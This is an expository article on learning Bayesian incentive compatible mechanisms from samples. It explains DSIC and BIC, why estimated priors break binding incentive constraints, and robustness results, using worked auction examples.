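# Learning Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms from samples: why exact truthfulness is hard and what ε-BIC guarantees

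## Mechanisms, priors and two kinds of truthfulness

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and computer science, studies how to choose the rules of an auction, a market or a collective decision when the participants hold information that the designer lacks. The designer commits to the rules, and the participants then report what they know, but they may lie if lying benefits them. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when each participant does best by reporting honestly. In the Bayesian version, honesty only has to be best on average over the probability distribution of the other participants' private information. Designers rarely know this distribution, but they have past data. Research on learning Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms from samples examines how much truthfulness a designer can guarantee from this data.

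### A sale to two bidders

Suppose a seller has one painting and two bidders. Each bidder knows the most they would pay for it, but the seller and the other bidder do not. This private information is the bidder's *type*, written $t_1$ for one bidder and $t_2$ for the other. Here a type is a single number. When several items are for sale, it is usually a list with one value per item. In general, a type can be any information that determines how much each possible outcome is worth to the bidder.

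The seller asks both bidders for their types and receives two reports, $r_1$ and $r_2$, which may or may not be true. A mechanism consists of an allocation rule $x$, which turns the reports into a decision about who gets the painting (a lottery, possibly), and a payment rule $p$, which turns the same reports into an amount $p_i$ for each bidder $i$ to pay. Utility is value minus payment. Writing $t_{-i}$ for what everyone except bidder $i$ reports, the utility of a bidder who has type $t_i$ and reports $r_i$ is

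$$u_i(t_i;\, r_i, t_{-i}) = v_i\big(t_i,\, x(r_i, t_{-i})\big) - p_i(r_i, t_{-i}).$$

The true type appears only in the value $v_i$. A lie can change who gets the painting and at what price, but not what the painting is worth to the liar.

In most real auctions, bidders name prices strategically rather than report their true values. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, explained why theorists can nonetheless restrict themselves to mechanisms of the kind just described. In any auction where bidders follow equilibrium strategies, the seller could instead collect the true values, work out the bid each bidder would have placed, and run the original auction on those bids. Everyone's expected utility would stay the same. If a bidder could gain by lying to the seller, that bidder could also have gained by bidding differently in the original auction, which contradicts the equilibrium. This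 is the *revelation principle*, and it turns the search for a good auction into a search for a good pair $(x, p)$ under which truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

### Honesty against every report, and honesty on average

Let the values lie between 0 and 1, and let the higher report win the painting. In a second-price auction the winner pays the loser's report. Consider a bidder who values the painting at 0.8. If the rival reports 0.6, honesty wins the painting at 0.6 for a utility of 0.2; any other winning report leads to the same price, and a losing report leads to nothing. If the rival reports 0.9, honesty loses and yields 0, while a winning lie would cost 0.9 for something worth 0.8. The bidder's own report decides whether the bidder wins and has no effect on the price, so the truth is a best report whatever the rival does. A mechanism with this property is *dominant-strategy incentive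 compatible*, or DSIC. Formally, for every bidder $i$, every type $t_i$ and every false report $r_i$,

$$u_i(t_i;\, t_i, t_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(t_i;\, r_i, t_{-i}) \qquad \text{for every } t_{-i}.$$

The Bayesian notion needs one more ingredient. The *prior* $D$ is the true probability distribution from which the bidders' types come. In the basic model the types are independent, so that $D = D_1 \times \dots \times D_n$ for $n$ bidders, and a bidder learns nothing about the rivals by looking at his or her own type. Write $D_{-i}$ for the part of the prior that concerns everyone except $i$. A bidder's *interim utility* is the expected utility of someone who already knows his or her own type but not yet the others':

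$$U_i(t_i, r_i) = \mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}\sim D_{-i}}\big[\,u_i(t_i;\, r_i, t_{-i})\,\big].$$

A mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible*, or BIC, if no type can raise its interim utility by lying when the others are truthful. That is, $U_i(t_i,t_i) \ge U_i(t_i,r_i)$ for every $i$, $t_i$ and $r_i$, or, written out in full,

$$\mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}\sim D_{-i}}\big[\,u_i(t_i;\, t_i, t_{-i})\,\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}\sim D_{-i}}\big[\,u_i(t_i;\, r_i, t_{-i})\,\big].$$

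The BIC inequality uses the same utilities as the DSIC inequality, but averages them over $D_{-i}$ instead of having to hold for every $t_{-i}$. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, writes both conditions for finitely many types. The BIC inequality there is a sum that weights each combination of the others' types by its prior probability, while the DSIC inequality has no weights. One can therefore check whether a mechanism is DSIC from the rules $x$ and $p$ alone, but checking whether it is BIC also requires $D$. If types are correlated, the average is over the others' types conditional on $t_i$. Makur, Mertzanidis and colleagues (2023) define BIC "with respect to" a distribution this way in *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance*.

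A small change to the painting sale separates the two conditions. The higher report still wins, but now the winner pays half of his or her own report. A bidder of type $t$ who reports $r$ wins if the rival's type is below $r$. Call the probability of that $F(r)$; the interim utility is then

$$F(r)\left(t - \tfrac{r}{2}\right).$$

If the rival's type is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then $F(r) = r$, and the expression becomes $rt - r^2/2$, which is largest at $r = t$. The mechanism is therefore BIC under the uniform prior, but it is not DSIC. Against a rival who reports 0.2, a bidder of type 0.8 earns 0.4 by being honest and 0.65 by reporting 0.3. But the bidder does not know the rival's report in advance, and a report of 0.3 loses to every rival between 0.3 and 0.8. On average the lie lowers the bidder's utility from 0.32 to 0.195. This mechanism is the result of applying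 the revelation principle to an ordinary sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays his or her bid, because two bidders with uniform values each bid half their value in equilibrium. The prior enters the calculation through $F$, and the factor of one half suits the uniform distribution in particular.

A mechanism is DSIC exactly when it is BIC under every prior. If truthful reporting is best against each $t_{-i}$, it is also best on average under any prior, so DSIC implies BIC. Conversely, a mechanism that is BIC under every prior is BIC under a prior that puts all its weight on one particular $t_{-i}$. Applying this to each $t_{-i}$ gives the DSIC inequality.

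### Willingness to take part

Bidders can also stay away. Myerson assumed that the seller cannot force anyone into an auction that offers less expected utility than staying out, which is worth zero. This condition is *individual rationality*, or IR, and it comes in two strengths. A mechanism is *interim* IR if a truthful bidder of any type does not expect to lose by taking part:

$$U_i(t_i, t_i) \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every } i \text{ and } t_i.$$

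It is *ex post* IR if a truthful bidder never in fact loses, whatever the others' types turn out to be:

$$u_i(t_i;\, t_i, t_{-i}) \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every } i,\ t_i \text{ and } t_{-i}.$$

Both auctions above are ex post IR, since losers pay nothing and a truthful winner never pays more than the painting is worth to him or her. Suppose instead that each bidder pays half the square of his or her report, win or lose. Under the uniform prior, a bidder of type $t$ who reports $r$ has interim utility $rt - r^2/2$, the same as before, so this mechanism is also BIC. It is interim IR because a truthful bidder expects to gain $t^2/2$, but it is not ex post IR, since a truthful bidder of type 0.8 always pays 0.32 and gets no painting one time in five.

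Papers differ in which version of individual rationality they pair with BIC. Yao (2016), in *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction*, pairs BIC with the interim condition and DSIC with the ex post one. Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018), in *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization*, require nonnegative utility at every profile of types even for Bayesian mechanisms, and average only over the mechanism's own randomness. The choice matters for a seller who does not know the prior $D$, because the interim condition depends on $D$, as BIC does, while the ex post condition does not.

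### Why designers settle for the average

DSIC mechanisms need no prior, but DSIC is a stronger requirement than BIC, so fewer mechanisms meet it, and the best of those may bring in less money. For a single item, Myerson's theory gives the same maximum revenue under both notions. With several items and several bidders, requiring DSIC can reduce revenue, by about 2 per cent in a two-bidder, two-item example that Yao solved exactly.

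Whitmeyer located the source of the difference in the shape of the types. Fix the possible types and the possible prizes, and ask whether every BIC mechanism, in every environment that one can build from them and under every independent prior that gives each type positive probability, has a DSIC counterpart that leaves each type with the same interim utility and keeps the same expected total value. This is so if and only if the value of prize $z$ to type $t$ has the form

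$$M(t)\,f(z) + m(t) + g(z).$$

The term $m(t)$ is the same for every prize and $g(z)$ is the same for every type, so neither affects how types differ in their preferences among prizes. These differences depend only on the single number $M(t)$. For example, $M(t)$ can be a bidder's value for one painting, but a single number generally cannot capture separate values for a painting and a sculpture. With at least three types and three prizes, the utility functions that satisfy the condition form a set of measure zero.

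### From a known prior to samples

A designer who settles on BIC needs a prior. In *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, Cole and Roughgarden (2015) say that in most applications the prior comes from past data. They give the example of Yahoo!'s auctions for search keywords, where analysts derived value distributions from recent bids and used them to guide the choice of minimum prices per click.

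Myerson assumed that the seller knows the prior. Later work, which Hartline and Roughgarden began to pursue systematically in 2009, looked for prior-independent mechanisms, which do not use the prior but still earn revenue that compares well with the most an informed seller could earn. *Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?* (2018) describes the sample model as a slightly less demanding successor that keeps the same benchmark but lets the mechanism depend on samples from the unknown prior.

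Bidders' types are drawn from a prior $D = D_1 \times \dots \times D_n$ that the seller does not know. The seller receives $N$ independent draws from each $D_i$, uses them to choose a mechanism, and commits to it. New bidders then arrive, with types drawn from $D$ independently of the data, and the seller runs the mechanism on their reports. Because the data are complete before these bidders arrive, their reports cannot influence which mechanism they face. Gonczarowski and Weinberg set up the model for many items, with each bidder's value for each item drawn independently from its own distribution and the seller knowing an upper bound $H$ on the values.

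Each sample is a complete and truthful value, which is a generous assumption. A seller who knows a past buyer's value can tell whether that buyer would have accepted any given price, whereas posting a price and seeing whether the buyer accepted gives the answer only for that price. *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* (Jin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast.

The natural estimate of the unknown prior is the *empirical distribution*, which gives each observed sample equal weight. Suppose the past values are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 for the first bidder and 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 for the second. The empirical distribution $\hat D_1$ puts probability 1/4 on 0.2, 1/2 on 0.5 and 1/4 on 0.9, and $\hat D_2$ puts 1/4 on each of its values. Since the types are independent, the seller multiplies the two distributions to get $\hat D = \hat D_1 \times \hat D_2$. The pair (0.5, 0.8)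 then has probability 1/8, even if those two values never occurred together in a past auction. With several items, the product has one factor for each bidder and item.

Samples are random, and an unlucky seller may draw a set that looks nothing like $D$. Guarantees in this model therefore come with a failure probability $\delta$. If $S$ is the data and $\mathcal{A}$ the procedure that turns data into a mechanism, a guarantee has the form

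$$\Pr_{S,\,\mathcal{A}}\big[\,\mathcal{A}(S)\ \text{has the desired property under } D\,\big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over the observations and the algorithm's internal randomness, as Jin and colleagues specify for their own version. The average in the definition of BIC is over the rivals' types in the auction itself. With $\delta = 0.05$, the statement means that if very many sellers each drew their own data, at least about 95 in 100 of them would end up with a mechanism that has the property. It does not mean that one bidder in twenty gains from lying. Once a seller has chosen a mechanism, it either is or is not BIC under $D$.

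The property has to hold under the true distribution $D$. *Sample Complexity of the Second-Best Bilateral Trade* (Shi, Liu and Wan, 2026) states this for a market with one buyer, who has a private value, and one seller, who has a private cost. The designer sees independent samples from each side, and with probability at least $1-\gamma$ (where $\gamma$ is the paper's symbol for the same failure probability) the mechanism must be BIC and interim IR under $D$ and must not run an expected deficit. The designer must also choose a sample size without knowing $D$, so the usual guarantee covers every distribution in some class with a single $N$. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a weaker guarantee for a seller's revenue, in which the constants that govern how fast the shortfall shrinks may depend on the distribution.

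### Who knows the prior

Bidders, too, need to know how their rivals' types are distributed to compute their interim utilities. Myerson assumed that the seller and the bidders have the same assessment of the rivals' values, an assumption economists call a common prior. Under a DSIC mechanism, the bidders don't need this prior. *Information Elicitation for Bayesian Auctions* (2017) points out that it is then enough for the seller to know the distribution. The seller needs it only to choose a profitable mechanism.

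The reverse arrangement is also possible. In *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (Feng, Hartline and Li, 2021), a single buyer knows the distribution of her value, and the seller has one sample $s$ from it, which the buyer cannot see. The buyer names a bid $b$, gets the item if $b > s$, and pays a fixed multiple of the smaller of $b$ and $s$ whether or not she gets the item. Her best bid may be above or below her value, depending on the distribution, so the seller relies on knowledge that only the buyer has. *On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions in Prior-Independent Mechanism Design* (2022) covers the remaining case, in which neither side knows the distribution and the buyers need not form beliefs about one another.

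When a seller has learned a BIC mechanism from samples, BIC is still defined with respect to $D$, whatever the bidders believe about it. If the others are honest, a bidder does not gain on average by lying. But a bidder with mistaken beliefs about $D$ computes a different interim utility and may find a lie attractive. The economist Robert Wilson objected to mechanisms of this sort because, in the words of *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), they rely on details that are "common knowledge only within the model". Bergemann and Morris later made this objection precise for a broad class of settings, which includes sales like those above. In these settings, a designer can secure a given outcome rule in equilibrium under every possible structure of beliefs if and only if truth is a best reply at every profile of types when the others are honest. Where each bidder's value depends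 only on his or her own type, that condition is DSIC. Researchers who define BIC under $D$ while hiding $D$ from the seller in effect assume that the bidders know something the seller does not.

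## How an estimated prior breaks the incentive constraints

A mechanism that is BIC under a seller's estimate of the prior can reward lying under the true prior, even if the estimate is very good. An auction with two bidders and two possible values shows how.

### A fee set from data

A seller offers one item to two bidders. Each values it at 2 with probability $p$ and at 1 otherwise, independently of the other. Only a bidder who reports 2 can win, and a coin toss breaks ties. Anyone who reports 2 pays a fee, whether or not they win. A seller who knew $p$ would charge $2-p$. This seller has only $N$ past values, so she charges $2-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of 2s among them.

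Consider a bidder with value 2, a high type, whose rival is honest. The rival has value 1 with probability $1-p$, and then the bidder wins for certain. Otherwise the bidder wins half the time. The overall chance of winning is $1-p/2$, so honesty yields an interim utility of

$$2\left(1-\tfrac{p}{2}\right)-(2-\hat p)=\hat p-p.$$

If $\hat p$ is below $p$, an honest high type expects to lose $p-\hat p$, while reporting 1 yields 0. The high type's *misreport gain*, the most a bidder can add to interim utility by reporting a false type, is therefore $p-\hat p$. A low type earns 0 by reporting honestly and would lose money by reporting 2. The mechanism is thus BIC if and only if $\hat p\ge p$. The same condition determines whether it is interim IR, because an honest high type would otherwise expect a loss.

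For $p=0.5$ the binomial distribution gives these figures:

| Samples | Standard deviation of $\hat p$ | Chance that lying pays | Average gain when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 46.0% | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 49.6% | 0.004 |

With a hundred times as much data, the typical gain is about ten times smaller, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound on the error that shrinks at the same rate for every $p$. But the chance that some gain exists rises slightly, because $\hat p$ equals 0.5 exactly in 8 per cent of samples of size 100 and in less than 1 per cent of samples of size 10,000. When it does not equal 0.5, the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

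Bidders are less likely to gain by lying if the seller pools the data from both. If the seller keeps a separate record for each, every bidder's fee depends on the estimate for the rival, and either estimate can be too low. The chance that at least one bidder gains by lying is then about 71 per cent with 100 samples per bidder and about 75 per cent with 10,000. The seller cannot check whether this has happened without knowing the true distribution, as *Distributionally Robust Pricing in Independent Private Value Auctions* (2020) points out.

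Suppose the seller also pays each bidder 0.1 for taking part, whatever they report. An honest high type then nets $0.1+\hat p-p$, which is negative only if the estimate is more than 0.1 too low. With $p=0.5$ and 100 samples, that happens less than 2 per cent of the time. A flat payment can therefore restore IR for small errors, at a cost of 0.2 per auction. But it raises the payoff from every report equally, so a high type still gains $p-\hat p$ by reporting 1 instead of the truth.

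### What bidders do about it

If $\hat p<p$, honest reporting by both bidders is no longer an equilibrium. In the symmetric equilibrium, a high type reports 2 with probability $\hat p/p$ and otherwise reports 1. Each bidder then faces a rival who reports 2 with probability $\hat p$, which makes a high type indifferent between the two reports. A seller who treats these reports as new data will see 2s with frequency $\hat p$, so the mistaken estimate will look correct.

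*Automated Design of Robust Mechanisms* (Albert, Conitzer and Stone, 2017) argues that this kind of failure is serious partly because it biases future estimates and leaves the seller unable to predict how the mechanism will perform. A mechanism that violates IR also drives bidders away, which does the most harm where there are few of them. The paper cites a US government report on four organisations that ran 19,688 reverse auctions (auctions in which suppliers compete to sell) in 2012, more than a third of which had a single bidder. By contrast, a seller who uses a poor estimate to set the minimum price in a second-price auction loses some revenue, but the bidders still have no reason to lie.

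### Why revenue leaves no room for error

The fee of $2-p$ is fragile because it is as high as it can be. An honest high type gets a payoff of exactly 0, the same as from lying, so the incentive constraint is *binding*, meaning it holds with equality. If the high type strictly preferred honesty, the seller could raise the fee slightly without changing anyone's report.

The same reasoning applies to menus of products and prices. *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (Madarász and Prat, 2010) studies a seller who offers such a menu to a single buyer. In the most profitable menu, every option has a binding incentive or participation constraint. If some option had none, the seller could charge a little more for it without losing sales. Because binding constraints have no slack, even a small estimation error violates them if it goes in the wrong direction.

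The same problem can arise without an up-front fee or the risk of a loss. Makur and colleagues give an example in which an honest bidder never pays more than the item is worth to him. Two bidders each have value 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the first bidder reports 2, he wins and pays 1.5. If he reports 1, he wins and pays 1 when the second bidder also reports 1; otherwise the second bidder wins and pays 2. When the first bidder's value is 2, he earns 0.5 by reporting it honestly. If he reports 1 instead, he earns 1 half the time, so his average is also 0.5. But if the second bidder's chance of having value 1 is really $0.5+\varepsilon$, he earns $0.5+\varepsilon$ on average by lying and still only 0.5 by being honest.

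As a seller extracts more of the bidders' value, more constraints bind. Albert and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Crémer and McLean for bidders whose types are correlated with something the seller can verify, such as the other bids. For almost every such distribution, a seller who knows the distribution exactly can collect the item's full value on average. Every type then expects zero utility, so every participation constraint binds, and a small error in the estimated distribution can push any type's expected utility below zero.

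Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, find the same pattern when a buyer of information keeps costs down. Two people label pictures as cats or tigers, which are equally common. Looking at a picture costs each of them 0.1, and each sees the right animal 90 per cent of the time. The buyer cannot check the labels, so each person receives a reward if the two labels agree and pays a penalty of the same size if they differ. Honest labels agree with probability 0.82, and the cheapest reward that makes looking worthwhile is 5/32, because

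$$(0.82-0.18)\times\tfrac{5}{32}=0.1.$$

If the true accuracy is 80 per cent, honest labels agree with probability 0.68 and the expected reward falls to about 0.056, which is too little to justify the effort of looking, so a labeller does better to guess. Raising the reward and penalty to 1 makes honest work worthwhile at any accuracy above about 66 per cent, but at 90 per cent accuracy the buyer then spends 0.64 per label instead of 0.1. Han and colleagues call the extra payment insurance.

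This problem can arise even when the designer does not care about money. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent who will receive one of several urns, each holding a random object. If the mechanism could compute expected values, it would give the agent the best urn for the reported type, and honesty would be optimal. But if it can only draw samples from the urns, it will sometimes choose the wrong one when two are nearly equal, and the agent may do better by exaggerating the difference between the objects. The paper concludes that sampling error "typically precludes exact incentive compatibility". The mechanism here needs an exact maximum, and a slight change in the expected values can change which urn is best.

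A misreport that barely benefits a bidder can cause the seller a large loss. With $p=0.5$ and $\hat p=0.496$, a high type who reports 1 gains 0.004, and the seller loses a fee of 1.504. Madarász and Prat trace such jumps to *non-local* constraints, under which a buyer is indifferent between the option meant for them and one meant for a very different buyer. The published version of their work, *Sellers with misspecified models* (2017), finds that where such constraints may bind, even a slight error about buyers' preferences can cause large losses that do not vanish.

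### Types that never appeared in the data

So far the seller has known which values are possible and has misjudged only how often they occur. But an auction designed for the empirical distribution has rules only for the types in the sample. If values are continuous, almost every new bidder has a value that is not in the sample. Even if the set of possible values is finite, the sample can miss rare ones. A value that occurs on average once in 10,000 draws has about a 37 per cent chance of being missing from a sample of 10,000.

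BIC covers every type, even rare ones, so the seller needs a rule for types missing from the sample. A careless rule creates a much larger gain from misreporting than a slightly wrong fee does. Suppose $p=\hat p=0.5$ in the two-bidder auction, so that the fee is 1.5, and a very rare bidder, missing from the sample, values the item at 3. If the seller turns away anyone who reports a value not in the sample, this bidder can report 2 instead and win three times in four, for a gain of about $3\times 0.75-1.5=0.75$, which more data about the common values will not reduce.

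To fill the gap, Gonczarowski and Weinberg's mechanism replaces a bidder's whole list of values if the reported value for any item is missing from the sample. It substitutes the list from the empirical distribution that would earn the bidder the most. The bidder with value 3 is then treated as a 2 and gains nothing by lying. Under the empirical distribution, no unseen type can profit from lying, because every report is now treated as a type that the distribution covers. Under the true prior, however, another list may be slightly better for the bidder than the one the mechanism chose. Gonczarowski and Weinberg note that BIC under the true prior and BIC under an empirical distribution do not imply each other.

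### Rounding values to a grid

Gonczarowski and Weinberg keep the number of possible types finite by rounding every sampled value down to a multiple of a small step $g$, and the finished auction rounds bids the same way. This rounding creates a further incentive to lie, which would remain even if the seller knew exactly how often each rounded value occurred.

Let $g=0.1$, and suppose a bidder values two paintings at 0.57 and 0.51. The auction rounds both values down to 0.5. A bidder who valued both paintings at 0.5 would be indifferent between them at the same price, so the auction may assign the second. The actual bidder prefers the first and would gain 0.06 from a report that wins it at the same price.

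Gonczarowski and Weinberg bound how much each step can add to a bidder's gain from lying. Take $m$ items with additive values and an auction that is exactly BIC for the rounded empirical distribution. Given enough samples, moving to the rounded true prior changes each interim utility by at most $mg$, with high probability. In the worst case, the utility from truthful reporting falls by $mg$ and the utility from a lie rises by $mg$, so a bidder can gain up to $2mg$ by lying. Moving from rounded to actual values can add another $2mg$, for a total of $4mg$. A finer grid lowers this bound, but the seller must then learn about more possible values from the same data.

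### When the seller can do without the estimate

The seller in the two-bidder auction never needed the fee. Suppose that only a report of 2 can win, as before, but the winner pays 2 and the loser pays nothing. A high type earns 0 from any report, and a low type who reports 2 risks paying 2 for something worth 1. Honesty is a best report whatever the rival does, so the auction is DSIC. The item sells unless both bidders have value 1, so expected revenue is

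$$2\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]=2p(2-p),$$

which is also what two honest bidders would pay in expected fees of $2-p$ each. The revenue is the same, and no estimate of $p$ enters the rules. Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis (2020), in *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence*, observe that a seller of a single item can keep exact truthfulness in this way. With several items, they find it unavoidable that a mechanism built without the true distributions is only approximately BIC.

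Yao's two-item example, in which BIC earns 2 per cent more than DSIC, shows what changes. Two bidders value each of two items at 1 or 2, with equal probability and independently. Yao's optimal BIC auction favours bidders who value an item at 2. If there are none, the item can still go to someone who values the other item at 2. The seller must keep a bidder with values (2, 2) from understating one of them. From Yao's rules one can work out what this bidder earns against each honest rival:

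| Rival's values | Honest report | Reporting (2, 1) | Reporting (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Both lies do as well as honesty on average, so both constraints bind. Now suppose the rival values the first item at 2 with probability $q_1$ and the second at 2 with probability $q_2$. Reporting (2, 1) then gains $(q_1-q_2)/4$ over honesty, and reporting (1, 2) gains $(q_2-q_1)/4$. If the true probabilities are $q_1=0.51$ and $q_2=0.50$, the first lie is profitable, and if they are reversed, the second is. Any difference between $q_1$ and $q_2$ makes one of the lies profitable, whereas an overestimate of $p$ was harmless in the auction with the fee.

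To make the same allocation DSIC, the seller would have to raise the honest payoff to 1/2 in both middle rows, so that neither lie is profitable against any particular rival. This would raise the average from 3/8 to 1/2 and lower expected revenue from 51/16 to 25/8. Yao proves that no DSIC auction can earn more here. If the higher value were 3 or more instead of 2, selling the items separately would be optimal and the revenue gap would disappear.

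A seller can always avoid the problem by using a DSIC mechanism, but how much revenue this loses depends on the setting. When all the values are independent and each bidder's values add up across items, *An n-to-1 Bidder Reduction for Multi-item Auctions and its Applications* (2014) shows that a DSIC mechanism can earn at least a constant fraction of the best BIC revenue. When values are correlated across bidders, there is no such guarantee, even for one item, because Crémer and McLean's mechanisms can earn more than DSIC ones by an unbounded factor.

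## What finitely many samples cannot secure

A seller who sets a fee from an estimate can end up with a mechanism that rewards lies, however much data she has. If she requires a procedure that never produces such a mechanism, she is limited to DSIC mechanisms. If she accepts a probability of at most $\delta$ of producing one, she has more choice, but in some settings no fixed number of samples is enough to get close to the best outcome.

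### Certainty requires dominant strategies

Suppose each bidder has finitely many possible types and the seller knows what they are. A prior has *full support* if it gives every type of every bidder positive probability. Under such a prior, any data set can occur. For example, if bidders value the item at 2 only 1 per cent of the time, a hundred 2s in a row are extremely unlikely but possible.

Suppose the seller chooses mechanism $M$ after seeing data $S$. If $M$ is not BIC under some full-support prior, a seller who faces that prior has a positive chance of drawing $S$ and choosing $M$. To rule this out, she must choose a mechanism that is BIC under every full-support prior, whatever data set she draws.

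A mechanism that is BIC under every full-support prior is DSIC, for nearly the same reason as one that is BIC under every prior. A prior that puts all its weight on one profile $t_{-i}$ lacks full support, but we can approximate it with a full-support prior that gives each rival $j$ type $t_j$ with probability $1-\eta$ and spreads the remaining $\eta$ over that rival's other types. As $\eta$ shrinks to zero, the BIC inequality converges to the DSIC inequality at $t_{-i}$.

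Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu (*Locally robust implementation and its limits*, 2012) credit the result to Ledyard (*Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*, 1978) for the case in which each agent's value depends only on their own type. They credit Bergemann and Morris (*Robust Mechanism Design*, 2005) for the case in which values also depend on the others' types. The supplement to Bergemann and Morris's paper gives conditions under which the equivalence holds for common priors with full support, and these conditions cover utilities equal to value minus payment.

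In the two-bidder auction with a fee, a seller who must be certain that bidders have no reason to lie cannot use the data to set the fee. Only a bidder who reports 2 can win, and everyone who reports 2 pays $f$. A bidder with value 2 has no reason to lie if $p\le 2-f$, and a bidder with value 1 has no reason to lie if $p\ge 2-2f$. Both conditions hold for every $p$ between 0 and 1 only if $f=1$. At that fee, reporting truthfully is optimal whichever value the rival has, so the auction is DSIC. But when $p=0.5$ it earns 1 on average, while a seller who knew $p$ would earn 1.5.

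This seller could have earned 1.5 with a different DSIC auction, in which the winner pays 2 and the loser pays nothing. More generally, Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, prove that when utilities are linear and types are independent single numbers, every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart with the same interim utilities and expected total surplus. Outside this setting the equivalence generally fails, and requiring DSIC can reduce revenue, as in Yao's two-item example.

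### Accepting a small chance of failure

A seller who accepts a failure probability $\delta$ can use mechanisms that are not DSIC. Suppose she lowers her fee by a cushion $c$, charging $2-\hat p-c$ or 1, whichever is higher. The auction is then BIC unless her estimate $\hat p$ is too low by more than $c$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of such an error is at most $e^{-2Nc^2}$. With $c=0.1$ and 150 past values, this probability is below 5 per cent for every $p$. At $p=0.5$ the cushion costs her about 0.1 per auction.

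If her estimate is 0.5, the fee is 1.4. A high type who meets another high type then pays 1.4 for a 50% chance of winning an item worth 2, and would have done better by reporting 1. The auction is therefore not DSIC, but reporting truthfully is strictly better on average, and a small error in the estimate does not change that.

For finite types, there is only one alternative to a strict preference of this kind: the bidder must be indifferent between truth and the lie against every combination of rivals. To see why, fix a bidder $i$, a true type $t_i$ and a lie $r_i$. Let

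$$g(t_{-i})=u_i(t_i;\,t_i,t_{-i})-u_i(t_i;\,r_i,t_{-i})$$

be the advantage of honesty at one profile, and let $G(D)$ be its average under an independent prior $D$:

$$G(D)=\sum_{t_{-i}} g(t_{-i})\prod_{j\ne i}D_j(t_j).$$

Suppose $D$ has full support and a mechanism is BIC under every independent prior in a small neighbourhood of $D$. Then either $G(D)>0$, so the constraint is slack, or $g(t_{-i})=0$ for every $t_{-i}$, so the constraint binds at every profile.

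The proof uses the fact that $G$ is linear in each rival's distribution when the others stay fixed. Suppose $G(D)=0$. For each rival $j$ and each type $a$, let $q_j^a$ be the distribution that results from moving a small share $s$ of the probability onto $a$:

$$q_j^a=(1-s)D_j+s\,e_a,$$

where $e_a$ puts all its weight on $a$. Averaging these distributions with weights $D_j(a)$ gives back $D_j$. Linearity therefore yields

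$$G(D)=\sum_{a}\Big(\prod_{j\ne i}D_j(a_j)\Big)\,G(q^{a}),$$

where the sum runs over all profiles $a$ of the rivals' types and $q^a$ gives each rival $j$ the distribution $q_j^{a_j}$. The mechanism is BIC under each of these nearby priors, so no $G(q^a)$ is negative. All the weights are positive and the total is zero, so every $G(q^a)$ is zero. Finally, $e_a$ equals $\big(q_j^a-(1-s)D_j\big)/s$, which is itself a combination of the nearby distributions. Replacing the rivals' distributions by such combinations, one rival at a time, shows that $g$ is zero at every profile.

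The lemma applies to learned mechanisms because a fixed number of samples cannot distinguish priors that are close enough. Suppose a procedure takes $N$ samples and returns an exactly BIC mechanism with probability at least $1-\delta$ under every independent prior. Let $K$ be the number of possible type profiles, counting all bidders. The proof needs the BIC inequalities only at $K$ nearby priors. If $s$ is tiny, data from $D$ look almost exactly like data from any of these priors, so the mechanism is BIC under all $K$ with probability at least about $1-K\delta$. Since $s$ can be arbitrarily small, with probability at least $1-K\delta$ under $D$, every constraint is either slack or binds at every profile. For two bidders with two possible values each and $\delta=0.01$, this probability is at least 96 per cent.

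Yao's optimal auction fails this test because a bidder with values (2, 2) is indifferent only on average across rivals. The auction in which the winner pays 2 does pass, because a high type is indifferent against every rival.

Jehiel and colleagues find the same division when a designer knows the agents' beliefs only approximately. A condition that holds as a strict inequality on average survives a small change in beliefs, even if it fails at some profiles, while an equality survives only if it holds at every profile. In one of their examples, an agent of type $\theta_1$ values a project at $\theta_1(3\theta_2-1)$, where $\theta_2$ is the other agent's type. The project goes ahead if $\theta_1$ is above a cutoff, say 0.4, and the agent then pays what the project would be worth to type 0.4. Type 0.8 gains 0.2 on average if $\theta_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1, but loses 0.4 if $\theta_2=0$.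 Honesty remains optimal as long as the agent believes that $\theta_2$ averages more than 1/3.

Their main theorem is that if types have several dimensions and each agent's value depends on both types, the equalities generically have no solution, so no suitably regular decision rule is locally robust. The theorem does not cover the sales considered here, in which each bidder knows their own value for the items.

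Equalities matter more in mechanisms without money. *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model* (Dasgupta and Mishra, 2020) studies the assignment of objects to people who report only rankings. In the *probabilistic serial* mechanism, everyone "eats" shares of their favourite remaining object at the same speed, and each share becomes a probability of receiving that object. If all rankings are equally likely, reporting honestly maximises a person's expected utility for any utilities that fit their ranking. But this requires that swapping two neighbouring objects in a report leave the average chance of receiving every other object unchanged. For this to hold after small changes in the prior, the swap must leave those chances unchanged at every profile of reports, which it does not do under the probabilistic serial mechanism.

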